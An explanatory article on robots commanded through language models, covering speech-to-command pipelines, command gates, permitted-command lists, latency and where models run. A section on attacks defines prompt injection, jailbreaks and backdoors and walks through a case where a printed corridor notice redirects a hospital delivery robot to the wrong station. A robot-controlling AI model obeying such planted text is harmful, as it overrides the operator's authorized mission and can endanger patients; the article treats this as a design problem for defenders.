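# Robots commanded through large language models: central computing, permitted-command lists and their weaknesses

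## What are the parts of a robot that takes its orders through a language model?

Some robots take orders in ordinary speech. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text that produces text, interprets the order and outputs an action for the robot to carry out. Engineers often run the LLM and other large networks on computers outside the robot, where one model, called a central neural network, can serve many robots. Because an LLM's output is hard to predict and a robot can run into people, many designs add a permitted-command list of the actions the robot may execute, with limits on their parameters, and the robot refuses anything outside it.

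Hospitals already use delivery robots, mostly for dull trips between clinical departments, laboratories, pharmacies and storage areas. Some are a mobile base with a cabinet on top, and others have an arm. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) lists tasks staff may still have to do even when the robot travels on its own: loading it, confirming receipt, dealing with access problems and recovering from a failed trip.

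*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives a good running example. An operator asks such a robot to carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor, carry that one package and run its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver to any other station.

### From microphone to motor

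The parts come in roughly this order, though some designs merge or skip a few of them.

| Part | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and microphone | Light, sound, distances, battery charge | Images, audio, numbers |
| Speech-to-text | Audio | A transcript |
| LLM | The transcript and a description of the sensor readings | A proposed action, or a request for another network |
| Central neural network | The request, often with camera images | A plan or a series of movements |
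| Command gate | A proposed command | The same command, or a refusal |
| Controller | An accepted command | Motor signals |
| Motors | Motor signals | Movement |

If the LLM handles only text, other software has to describe the world in words. A vision network captions the camera image, another program writes out the battery level and the robot's position, and the LLM receives these with the transcript. The LLM gets no visual information that the caption omits. Newer models need less of this supporting software. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026) presented in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, accepts streamed audio and video directly, so it can work without a separate speech-to-text stage.

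The command gate determines whether a proposed command is passed on for execution. To give the gate something definite to check, the LLM usually has to output a structured call, which is a machine-readable action with a name and typed parameters such as a destination or a speed. A gate made of ordinary program code is called deterministic because it always gives the same result for the same input. A gate that consults another LLM may give different results for the same input.

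A lab exercise at Politehnica Bucharest uses about the smallest complete system of this kind. Students connect an LLM to Pupper, a small four-legged robot, and the LLM may return only commands from a list of eight, among them MOVE_FORWARD, SIT and STOP. A safety filter checks the output before the robot's software runs anything. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives a longer list of skills for a robot in a hospital room. These include going to a location and picking up or releasing an object, but also deleting remote data and switching a machine's power, so a command can do harm without moving the robot.

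The parts form a loop. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback as a separate component, alongside planning, translation and execution. After the robot moves, its sensors record the outcome, and the LLM receives the new state and can revise the plan. This feedback only helps if the model can tell how far a task has got. Hansen and Xu report that in Google's own tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress with 57.4% accuracy, better than the rival models in the comparison, though some of its errors were presumably only one band out.

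On the robot itself, most of these parts are separate programs that need a way to exchange messages. Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) is widely used for this. The ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* page describes it as middleware that passes typed messages between processes, so it isn't an operating system in the usual sense. A topic is a named channel for continuous data, and the documentation's *Topics* page gives sensor readings and robot state as typical uses. A service is a request that gets a single response. An action is for longer jobs. According to the tutorial *Understanding actions*, it has a goal, a stream of feedback and a result, and the requesting program can cancel it midway. The trip to Station 101 would be an action, and the obstacle readings along the way would arrive on a topic.

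### Planner or translator

The LLM can do either of two jobs in this chain, and which one it does matters a lot for checking its output.

In the planner arrangement, the LLM itself breaks the goal into steps and outputs each as a structured call: go to Pharmacy Desk A, wait for loading, go to Station 101. Conventional navigation software drives the robot. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on ROS 2, with an allowlist check between the model and the robot. *LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) describes another, in which the LLM runs as one ROS program among others and calls control and perception tools that developers have registered. If the LLM runs off the robot, the design needs no other central neural network.

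In the translator arrangement, the LLM only turns the nurse's sentence into a clear request, and other central networks plan the task or generate the movement. The network that generates movement is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language backbone combines those with the instruction (and sometimes with the robot's joint positions), and an action decoder outputs the movement, for instance as gripper velocities or joint torques. Some VLAs output a sequence of future movements from a single observation. This process need not include a named command such as "navigate".

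The distinction between planner and translator is less clear in real systems. ER 2 plans the steps of a task, but what happens next depends on the tools that developers declare for it, and a tool can be an ordinary navigation interface or an entire VLA. In a demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, ER 2 calls the robot's own functions for navigation and arm movement, which is the planner arrangement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same model coordinating with a VLA that can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips, which is much closer to the translator arrangement. In practice, the arrangement depends on whether the language model's final output is a named command or an instruction for another network to interpret.

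### Where the gate goes

A gate can sit before the central network, after it, or in both places.

In the planner arrangement, a gate before the LLM receives only the raw transcript. It could check which account or microphone the order came from, but a list of permitted commands is little use there, because nobody can write down every way of asking for a delivery. A gate after the LLM receives a structured call and can compare the name and each parameter with the list, so that is the natural place for the list. Builders can still use both gates, checking the sender before the LLM and the command after it.

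The translator arrangement is more awkward because a builder who wants to control both the errand and the movement needs a gate on each side of the central network. The gate before the network receives a readable request, such as "deliver this package to that station". It can block a wrong destination, but it can't block a turn that will pass too close to a bed, because the movement doesn't exist yet. The gate after the network receives speeds, joint angles or positions. It can cap the speed and keep the robot out of a forbidden zone, but it can't always catch a wrong destination, because the numbers for the first ten metres towards Station 101 and Station 103 may be identical.

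Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, note that a VLA may not expose its picture of the world, its reasoning or its plan, so an outside program may have nothing to inspect between the model's input and its output. The 61 records of defence research that they collected up to 15 August 2026 deal mainly with protecting the action stage and the running robot, both late in the chain. This is a count of papers, so it shows where researchers have put their effort, not where defences work best.

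Commercial announcements can be vague about whether a separate program checks each tool call against a list. Parada describes a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether ER 2 refuses unsafe tool calls, and mentions traditional physical safety measures, but does not describe such a program. Since developers supply the tools, they can put a deterministic gate in the code that runs each one. If the tool is a VLA, the gate sits before the network and has the limits just described.

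### Why use a language model at all

A robot with eight buttons would avoid most of these problems, and classical designs came close to that. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes how programmers wrote a library of skills and gave each one a text label, which people used to command the robot.

Hospital staff word delivery requests in different ways. One nurse says "take this up to 101", another asks whether 101 could have it before half past two, and a third mentions the station before the package. A hand-written parser handles the wordings its programmer anticipated. A language model converts a sentence into an embedding, a set of numbers that captures much of its meaning, so an unexpected wording can still have an embedding close to that of "deliver the package to Station 101". Hunt and colleagues add that this lets people who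 know the work but not the programming command the robot and follow what it is doing.

The LLM's flexibility can also make a robot inconsistent. Huang and colleagues cite research in which two instructions with the same meaning, one with "pick up" and the other with "grab", could lead a robot to behave differently. The case for using the LLM to interpret speech doesn't extend to checking commands, where the hospital wants the same answer every time.

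### How the design developed

The approach took shape in 2022 with SayCan, in which an LLM suggested actions and the system selected from a list of skills the robot had already learned, based on what it could physically do. This list recorded the robot's abilities rather than its permissions. Inner Monologue fed results back to the LLM so that the plan could change partway through, and Code as Policies used an LLM to write robot programs. In 2023, VoxPoser used LLM reasoning to produce cost maps, which mark where a robot arm should and should not go. Li and colleagues describe RT-2, from the same year, as the turning point. It treated robot movements as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text, and its developers trained it on web data and robot demonstrations together.

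VLAs have largely replaced those early systems. RT-2 was followed by OpenVLA, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, and π0, which targets fast and dexterous handling. Li and colleagues now describe single-network VLAs as becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use a reasoning model to make the plan and a VLA to turn it into low-level commands. Gemini Robotics 2 pairs models this way and comes with a smaller VLA for robots that must work without a network connection. *ROSClaw* and *LEO-RobotAgent* still use the planner arrangement, with much stronger models as planners.

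### Three questions about a command

Much of the writing on these robots concerns attacks and relies on a few terms. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the LLM treats as an instruction; a robot may read it on a sign or hear it from a voice in the corridor. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Huang and colleagues point out that, in an attack on a robot, the output must also be a command the robot can execute. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that a particular phrase, object or situation later triggers.

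Suppose the robot is on its way to Station 101 when its camera picks up a printed notice giving Station 103 as the new destination. The notice may be genuine, out of date or malicious. The LLM treats it as an update and outputs a call to navigate to Station 103. Whether the gate should pass that call depends on what its builder meant it to check.

The command is well formed because it has a known name and a destination of the right type. A program can check this from the command alone.

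The action is also safe in this situation, because the route is clear and the speed is within limits. Safety depends on the situation, since the same instruction to move forward can be harmless in open space and dangerous next to a person. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore write safety as a function S(s, a), which takes the current state s of the robot and its surroundings along with the action a, and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe.

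No one entitled to order the action did so. The operator authorized Station 101, and a piece of paper on a wall does not change that authorization. In Chepuri and Srivastava's notation, an action is authorized only if it belongs to Π_M(s, t), the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t. To test this, the gate needs a trustworthy record of the mission, which better cameras cannot replace.

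A plain permitted-command list checks the form of a command and, by limiting things like speed and region, some of its safety. It doesn't include who gave the order, so the trip to 103 is allowed if both stations are on the list.

Chepuri and Srivastava divide the checks slightly differently. They check a command's form at an earlier stage, and besides safety and authorization they check liveness, which means whether the robot can still make useful progress. A robot that refuses the detour and then stands in the corridor still fails to deliver the medicine. They would have the robot ask the operator what to do, or accept a new destination that the operator has signed.

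## How does a spoken sentence become a movement?

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped halfway through a doorway, and a nurse tells it to move forward one metre. Even an order this simple changes form several times before the wheels turn.

| Step | What the order looks like (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Sound | A second or two of audio |
| Transcript | "move forward one metre" |
| Prompt | The transcript, plus rules, a list of capabilities and sensor descriptions |
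| Structured call | move_forward, 1.0 m, 0.2 m/s |
| ROS 2 message | A forward velocity of 0.2 m/s |
| Movement | The wheels turn for about five seconds |
| Report back | "Travelled 0.93 m" |

### From sound to prompt

Most systems ignore most of what the microphone picks up. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant for autonomous racing cars that waits for a wake word and then transcribes the speech on a local computer. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a system whose speech program forwards an order to the planner only if it ends with "execute". Three people each spoke 30 commands to that system, and on average it recognised and forwarded 97.9% of them correctly. The errors occurred in longer orders with several steps. Three speakers are too few to predict much about how well the system would work in a noisy hospital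 ward.

A transcript contains little more than the words. The tone of voice, the direction of the sound and the speaker's identity are lost unless another program records them. If the recogniser outputs "nine metres" when the speaker said "one metre", the text looks as plausible as a correct transcript.

Some newer systems skip the separate transcription step. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) sent raw audio to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to control a robotic arm on a wheelchair, partly to avoid transcription errors on short commands. Xiao spoke 60 test utterances, 40 of them different wordings of four supported requests and 20 ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system responded correctly to 55. It still logs a transcript, but the same model writes the transcript and interprets the order, so a misheard word could affect both.

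Software then assembles the prompt, which is all the text the LLM receives, and the nurse's order may be a small part of it. ROSClaw, the ROS 2 system from Cardenas and colleagues, is a good example because they describe each part separately. It has four tiers:

1. The user interface, such as a chat app or a web page.
2. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that manages the conversation and calls whichever LLM the builder has chosen.
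3. The ROSClaw plugin, which contains the tools, the command gate and the log.
4. The robot's own ROS 2 programs.

ROSClaw's users normally type their orders, so a builder would have to add speech recognition in front for the nurse.

The plugin also gives the LLM a description of the robot. A discovery program regularly inspects the running ROS 2 software and publishes a manifest, a list of every topic, service and action with its message type. ROSClaw inserts this manifest into the system prompt, the standing instructions the LLM receives with the user's message. For TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the manifest includes the velocity topic, the laser scan, the camera and the odometry (the robot's running estimate of its own movement). It also gives the speed limits, 1.0 metre per second forwards and 1.5 radians per second when turning. The prompt adds only four rules, which require the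 LLM to check the sensors, obey the limits, explain its reasoning and plan again if blocked.

Because the software generates the manifest automatically, moving ROSClaw to a new robot took 10 to 15 minutes of configuration and no changes to its source code. The manifest lists the robot's capabilities, and a separate permitted-command list determines what it is allowed to do.

### From prompt to wheels

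The LLM now has to output a structured call. Developers usually get it to do so by including a typed description of each tool in the input, as *MOMO* (2026) does for a robot arm. For the nurse's order, the call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_forward",
  "parameters": {
    "distance_m": 1.0,
    "speed_m_per_s": 0.2
  }
}
```

The nurse did not mention a speed, so either the LLM or a default setting has to supply one. Writing the speed into the call lets the gate check it. In Xiao and Cossovich's design, "bring the cup up so I can drink" produces a packet of six fields, including the cup as the target and a position near the mouth as the destination. Some orders leave out information that no default can supply. "Bring that" does not identify the object, so it produces a question to the user instead of a packet. A remark to a caregiver should produce no packet.

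ROSClaw's eight tools are more general than move_forward and correspond to the basic operations of ROS 2: publish to a topic, read a topic, call a service, start an action, read a setting, change a setting, list the topics and fetch a camera image. The same tools therefore work on a wheeled robot, a quadruped and a humanoid. But the LLM has to choose the right operation and fill in the message correctly. Malformed parameters, such as a speed that wasn't a number, accounted for 38% of the failures of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model, and 8% of those of Claude Opus 4.6. Another common failure was choosing the wrong operation, such as publishing to a topic when the job needed an action.

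According to Cardenas and colleagues' project page, "Move forward 1 meter" makes ROSClaw publish a velocity to the topic /cmd_vel. The standard message for this looks roughly like this:

```yaml
linear:  {x: 0.2, y: 0.0, z: 0.0}
angular: {x: 0.0, y: 0.0, z: 0.0}
```

The first number is the forward speed in metres per second, and the zeros in the second line mean that the robot doesn't turn. The message has no field for distance, so for the robot to travel one metre, some part of the system has to keep the speed at 0.2 for five seconds, or until the odometry reaches one metre, and then send a stop. The controller turns the velocity into motor signals. For longer trips, the LLM can give the navigation software a target position instead.

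When Cardenas and colleagues tested direct commands, the distance error ranged from 6 to 19 cm across the four LLMs. They measured the error using the robot's odometry, which on a wheeled robot usually counts wheel rotations, so the true error could be larger if a wheel slipped.

Other systems give the LLM a much smaller vocabulary. OM1, robot software from the company OpenMind, has four movement commands for a TurtleBot4. OpenMind's *Motion Planning TurtleBot4* lists them as "turn left", "turn right", "move forwards" and "stand still". Ordinary code converts each phrase into a velocity. This is easy to check, but none of the phrases can express one metre, so the distance in the nurse's order is lost.

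In the translator arrangement, the call goes to another network. Xiao and Cossovich's system converts each accepted packet into the exact instruction on which they trained their VLA, so the network that moves the arm never receives free-form speech. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps, which can happen even when the system interprets the order correctly.

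The last step is reporting back to the LLM. An action returns a result, but publishing to a topic doesn't confirm that the robot moved, so the LLM has to check the odometry. OpenMind's example code reports back in a loop. On each pass, the software combines the actions that have finished with the latest sensor descriptions in a new prompt, sends it to the LLM, logs the output and runs the resulting commands.

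### How sensor readings become text

ROSClaw can handle camera images in two ways. In native mode, an LLM that accepts images receives the raw frame. In bridged mode, a smaller vision model, GPT-5.2-mini, converts the frame into a scene description with fixed fields, which a text-only LLM can also use. On visual tasks, Cardenas and colleagues found a gap of 34 percentage points between the best and worst LLMs when the kinds of input were mixed, and 18 points when every LLM received the bridged description. They suggest that about half the difference came from perception rather than planning. Bridging makes the models easier to compare, but if the vision model misses a trolley, the trolley will be missing from the description that every LLM receives.

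*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much image descriptions leave out. A vision model described each image, and a separate text-only LLM answered multiple-choice questions using only the description. Strong proprietary models scored 9.2 to 16.4% lower this way than when answering from the image itself. Open models did worse, and in scenes relevant to robots the loss exceeded 40%. These were 2025 models, and the benchmark has about 50 questions per image, most of which a robot on one errand would never need answered. The average therefore gives little idea of the risk in a particular case. A caption can omit nearly everything in a corridor without affecting a delivery, but omitting a child in the doorway is dangerous even if the rest of the caption is complete.

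In an example from *RAVEN* (2026), a captioner describes chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", so a robot that later searches its stored captions for chicken thighs can't find them. *RAVEN* avoids this by storing a numerical representation of the image itself. *ORICF*, by Meseguer Valenzuela and Bartolín Arnau, instead reduces a camera frame to the number of people in it. That is enough to answer "How many people do you see?", the question in their demonstration, but not to determine whether anyone is in the way.

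Printed text reaches the LLM through character recognition, which converts letters in an image into a string. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a simulated robot that reads labels on objects this way and sends the text to an LLM. The string alone doesn't include the size of the print, where it was or what it was attached to. "Station 103" could be the name on a door, the address on another person's package or part of an old notice, and the LLM would receive the same characters in each case.

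The loss of information is easier to measure with laser scanners, which measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Dorzhiev's software takes 360 readings, groups them into eight sectors (front, front-right, right and so on), keeps the shortest distance in each and writes a description such as "front clear, left close". Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues also use eight sectors, each covering 45 degrees, in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025). Two metres from the robot, each sector is about 1.6 metres wide. A chair leg can therefore produce the same description as a solid wall. An open doorway can too, because the nearest part of its frame falls in the front sector.

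An LLM can also go wrong when a sensor is missing and the remaining readings fit more than one explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash their robot's sensor data and had it infer what kind of machine it was controlling. With the camera, it usually described a mobile robot. Without the camera, it repeatedly identified itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position, and its average score for this question fell from 3.27 to 1.66 out of 5. Another LLM did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but calling a wheeled robot a drone is clearly wrong.

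OM1 describes possible movements to the LLM instead of obstacles. OpenMind's *Motion Planning LiDAR A1M8* says the software tests nine precomputed paths against the laser readings, although the paths it lists add up to ten. The LLM receives only the paths on which the robot's body would clear every detected object. In the example settings, the software ignores anything more than 1.1 metres away, along with about 35 degrees of the view that the robot's own fittings might block. That range is reasonable for choosing the next small movement but not much use for planning a route down a corridor.

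Other parts of the robot can still use the original readings. Ordinary code in OM1 uses the laser data again to check the path just before a movement, and OpenMind's *Motion Planning Unitree Go2* describes checks during the movement too. A bad description can still lead the LLM to choose a poor action, but the path check doesn't depend on that description.

### What happens after a refusal

Suppose the nurse is in a hurry and the LLM proposes moving at 1.5 metres per second, above the limit of 1.0 metre per second. ROSClaw's gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the LLM, which can then propose a permitted speed, such as 0.8 metres per second.

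Cardenas and colleagues write this as a loop. At step t, the LLM receives an observation o_t and proposes a call u_t. The gate returns a decision d_t (allow or block) and a reason r_t. If the gate allows the call, it runs and produces an outcome y_t. If the gate blocks the call, r_t goes back to the LLM for another attempt. The log stores (t, o_t, u_t, d_t, r_t, y_t), with y_t left empty for blocked calls, so an engineer can examine commands that never reached the robot.

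Some evidence suggests that this feedback helps. With the same LLM and visible speed limits, ROSClaw completed 84.0% of structured tasks, against 75.5% for ROSA, a comparable system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that clearer refusals partly explain the difference. But the two systems also describe the robot and its tools differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the descriptions.

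Some models don't always use the reason to correct the command. In 19% of failures, the LLM kept proposing blocked commands without changing the parameters. The share was 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 31% for Llama 4 Maverick. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on these retries, although its developers planned to add one that would switch to a fallback or an emergency stop. Until then, the robot could stay in the doorway while the LLM repeated the same command.

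### Several models exchanging sentences

ROSClaw uses one LLM at a time, which communicates with the robot through typed calls. A late-2024 design relied much more on ordinary language. Four LLMs exchanged plain sentences, and programs for the camera and microphone added short descriptions to the same channel. Once a second, a data fuser combined these descriptions into a summary of the situation.

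The shared channel carried only about 40 bits per second. At that rate, one laser scan of 360 distances would take almost five minutes to send, since ROS 2 normally uses 32 bits for each distance. The design can only work if other programs first reduce the sensor data to a few words.

OpenMind's *Architecture* page describes OM1, a system in which captioning programs put sentences on a "natural language data bus" and a fuser combines them into one paragraph. A small LLM handles urgent actions, a larger one in the cloud does the longer planning, and a third critiques the robot's interaction with people every 30 seconds. The rules for these models are also sentences, which the builder can keep in a configuration file or download from a public blockchain. The blockchain makes it easier to confirm which rules the robot was given, but doesn't ensure that the LLMs follow them.

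Readable messages help an engineer find faults. If the robot hits a trolley and the log shows that the caption never mentioned it, the likely fault is in the vision model. If the caption did mention the trolley and the LLM proposed moving forward anyway, the likely fault is in the planner. The engineer can also replace one model with another fairly easily, since both take and produce English.

These messages can be readable and still be false. "The path ahead is clear" may be wrong because the camera has missed a glass door. The message also omits how reliable the reading was and how old it is, and somebody walking at normal speed covers more than a metre between two updates a second apart. An LLM's explanation of its own action needs similar caution, because it is also generated text and may not match the process that produced the action. Human review can catch some errors. *Talk to Me,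 Jarvis* displays every voice command at the operator's base station, so someone watching can notice that the system has misunderstood an order. But they can't tell from the displayed command that the sensor description has left out an obstacle.

### Different speakers in the same prompt

Once speech and sensor readings have been converted to text, they can end up in the same prompt. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the wheelchair user's. A wake phrase helps to separate orders from conversation, but anyone, including a visitor, can say it.

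In Dorzhiev's system, speech transcripts and printed text arrive on the same ROS 2 topic, and the LLM receives both as the user's message. The description of the laser readings goes into the system prompt, next to the developer's rules. OM1's fuser combines spoken commands and visual cues in one paragraph. For the robot in the doorway, that paragraph could include the nurse's order, a visitor saying "no, go back", the words "staff only" on the door and a warning about an object on the left.

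A builder can label each item in the prompt with its source, which probably helps the LLM interpret it. But the labels are also text in the prompt, and the LLM may confuse or ignore them, which an attacker can exploit. A more dependable design records the source of each input as separate data that the gate can read without going through the LLM.

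## What runs on the robot and what runs on a central computer?

Most designs divide the work by how quickly it must be done. Balance and obstacle avoidance run on the robot, and slower planning runs on a larger computer that may be in another room or another country. For example, a nurse can wait two seconds for a delivery robot to set off, but the robot has to react much sooner if somebody steps in front of it.

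Cardenas and colleagues found that planning in ROSClaw took a mean of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn (one prompt and the output it produces) across their four LLMs, with a 95th percentile of at most 3.8 seconds. Messages between ROSClaw and the robot took under 1 ms on a local connection, 5 to 10 ms through a WebSocket bridge and 20 to 100 ms over a peer-to-peer link. A faster link would therefore make little difference to a robot that plans this way.

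At ROSClaw's limit of 1 metre per second, the robot covers these distances before it can respond:

| Source of the delay | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a balance controller running at 1,000 Hz | 1 ms | 1 mm |
| One 100 ms control cycle | 0.1 s | 0.1 m |
| One LLM turn, at the slowest model's mean | 2.3 s | 2.3 m |
| One LLM turn, at the highest 95th percentile | 3.8 s | 3.8 m |

Braking adds to all of these. Driving slowly helps, but even at 0.2 metres per second the robot travels 46 cm during a 2.3-second turn, far enough to reach somebody's foot.

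ROSClaw took 6 to 15 turns per task, so each task includes roughly 8 to 35 seconds of waiting for the LLM. That delay is acceptable for taking medicine across a hospital. Cardenas and colleagues say that obstacle avoidance, force control and walking need control loops under 100 ms, and they leave these functions to dedicated controllers. The LLM can choose Station 101 as the destination, and the navigation software then steers around trolleys without further input from the LLM.

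Deciding where to run a vision-language-action model is harder. It generates the robot's movements, so it has to run several times a second, but it may be too large to run that fast on the robot's own computer.

### Onboard, nearby or remote

A builder can put a large network on the robot, on a server in the same building or in a distant data centre.

| | Onboard | Nearby server | Remote data centre |
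|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | No network delay, but a slower chip | A few milliseconds each way over good Wi-Fi | Roughly 10 to 100 ms each way, plus the local link |
| Model size | Small | Medium or large | Largest |
| Privacy | Images can stay on the robot | Images can stay in the building | Images usually leave the building |
| If the network fails | The model keeps running | The robot loses the model | The robot loses the model, and more links can fail |

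Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the delay for many combinations of model, chip and network. They add up two kinds of time:

total delay = time to compute each part of the model + time for each data transfer

Sending data over a network takes the network's fixed delay plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. The main example is π0, a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters in this configuration. One run takes about 53 ms on Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, and about 3 ms on a B100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. If the robot reaches a B100 over 5G, the total is 27.8 ms (3 ms of computing, 20 ms of fixed network delay for the round trip and about 5 ms to move the data), which is still faster than the onboard chip. Over 4G the total rises to 73 ms, so the onboard chip is faster.

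The server's advantage grows with model size. Thor runs the 9.1-billion-parameter version 3.9 times a second, while the B100 runs it 73.6 times a second. A hypothetical 81-billion-parameter version doesn't fit on Thor, but the B100 runs it 9.6 times a second.

These figures are optimistic. When Jiang and colleagues compared their predictions with a carefully tuned version of π0, the real software reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. Ordinary software can be much slower. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) gives 70 to 80 ms for a model of this kind on an A100, an older data-centre chip. Jiang and colleagues calculate 16 ms for π0 on the same chip. If the model takes 70 to 80 ms, moving images through ROS takes another 6 to 18 ms, and the robot needs a new result every 100 ms, only 2 to 24 ms remain for the trip to the server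 and back. The 20 ms of fixed delay on 5G would use most of that time or exceed it.

Measurements also show advantages to using a nearby server. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared Thor with servers and found that delay was up to about three times lower on a high-end server chip, even for small VLAs and with network delay included. It also cites earlier research in which running the model onboard cut battery life by up to about 45%.

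Meseguer Valenzuela and Bartolín Arnau found a similar benefit on a much smaller system. When they moved person detection and a 1.1-billion-parameter LLM from a mobile robot to a nearby server, the median load on the robot's processor fell from 95% to 16%. They estimate from processor load that the robot's computer would then draw 8.2 watts instead of 24. The estimate excludes the motors and the server. They didn't test a poor network connection, which is the most likely source of trouble in a hospital.

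How well onboard computing works depends partly on the speed a builder demands. *RoboECC* (2026) sets the requirement at more than 30 Hz and gives 3 to 5 Hz for unoptimised VLAs. Jiang and colleagues treat 10 Hz as acceptable, so the 19 Hz they calculate for π0 on Thor meets their threshold but not *RoboECC*'s. A VLA can also output a chunk of movements in one run, so the robot may move smoothly even when the model runs less often than the motors need commands. *VLA-HWBench* (October 2026) describes onboard VLAs as increasingly feasible on new hardware. That seems right for a small VLA doing familiar tasks, but the largest reasoning models still need a server.

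Privacy can determine where a model runs, even when the delays are similar. A vision-language-action model (VLA) on a server usually needs the robot's camera images, which in a hospital can show patients, screens and names on doors. Sending a caption instead reveals less but loses detail. If the images must be sent, a nearby server lets the hospital keep them on its own network.

### A slow model paired with a fast one

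Systems that pair a reasoning model with a movement model vary quite a lot, including in which parts need a network.

Google has explained most clearly which parts run where for the first version of its model. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the larger part of the VLA ran in the cloud and responded in under 160 ms. A smaller action decoder on the robot's computer turned its output into movements and was meant to compensate for the cloud's delay. The whole process, from camera image to movement, took about 250 ms.

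The current version, Gemini Robotics 2, separates reasoning from movement more clearly. ER 2 outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model card (2026). Developers reach it through Google's Gemini API, so it runs remotely. Hansen and Xu say ER 2 works out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes some of the pauses. Parada doesn't give control rates for the main VLA or say where it runs.

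ER 2 is fast for a reasoning model, but not fast enough to replace local control. In Google's test of finding the exact moment something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near. This extra precaution is useful, but it depends on the connection and on the model detecting the person.

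Google's smaller VLA runs entirely onboard, so it doesn't depend on a network connection. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists the model's weaknesses as unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints. The company still recommends separate low-level controllers for avoiding collisions, keeping balance and limiting force, along with safety functions in the hardware.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ran both models of its first system on the robot. Figure's *Helix* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that runs 7 to 9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter model that runs 200 times a second, each on its own chip. The large model continually updates a single vector, a list of numbers that represents what the robot should be doing. The small model combines the latest vector with fresh camera images and computes the robot's movements 22 to 29 times for every update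 from the large model. During training, Figure offset the two models' inputs in time to match the delay they would have on the robot.

The later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, adds a third level, a network of only 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. The 200 Hz model gives it target joint positions, and the large model still interprets language and chooses the sequence of behaviours. Figure does not say in that document where the networks run, although the fastest one would be very difficult to run over a network connection.

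Unlike ER 2's tool calls, the vector from Helix's large model contains no readable command, so a gate would have to check the final movements.

Splitting one model between server and robot, as Google did in 2025, can add delay. Jiang and colleagues calculated the timing for a split of π0 in which the server sends the robot a large set of intermediate values before each movement. That transfer alone would take 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G, so the split was usually slower than running everything onboard. A design that sends much less data, such as a single vector, would avoid most of this delay.

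A robot can also keep moving while it waits for a remote model. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a robot that stores each chunk of movements in a buffer, while a separate program sends them to the motors at a steady rate, so a slow response from the server doesn't interrupt the motion. However, *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that a result from the cloud describes the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. In Jiang and colleagues' slowest case, a 4G link to a distant data centre, the delay is 273 ms. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 27 cm in that time.

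### One network for many robots

A hospital with 30 delivery robots could run a copy of a model on each robot or run one model on a server for all of them. A server is often cheaper, because a robot driving down a long corridor needs little planning, so another robot can use the model in the meantime.

Sharing also makes improvements easier to distribute. Suppose the hospital fits new lift doors and one robot repeatedly fails to recognise them as open. Developers can collect its recordings, retrain and test the model, then update all 30 robots at once through the server. However, the model doesn't improve just because many robots use it, and the recordings raise the same privacy questions as any other images from a ward.

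A bad update reaches every robot just as easily. If a new version mistakes a glass door for an opening, all 30 robots may make the same mistake on the same morning. Giving each robot its own copy of the model doesn't prevent this if every copy receives the update. For example, both robots in Figure's demonstration used identical Helix weights, so any flaw in those weights would affect both. The operator can reduce the risk by updating two or three robots first and keeping the old version ready. An outage, by contrast, affects only the robots that depend on the shared service at the time.

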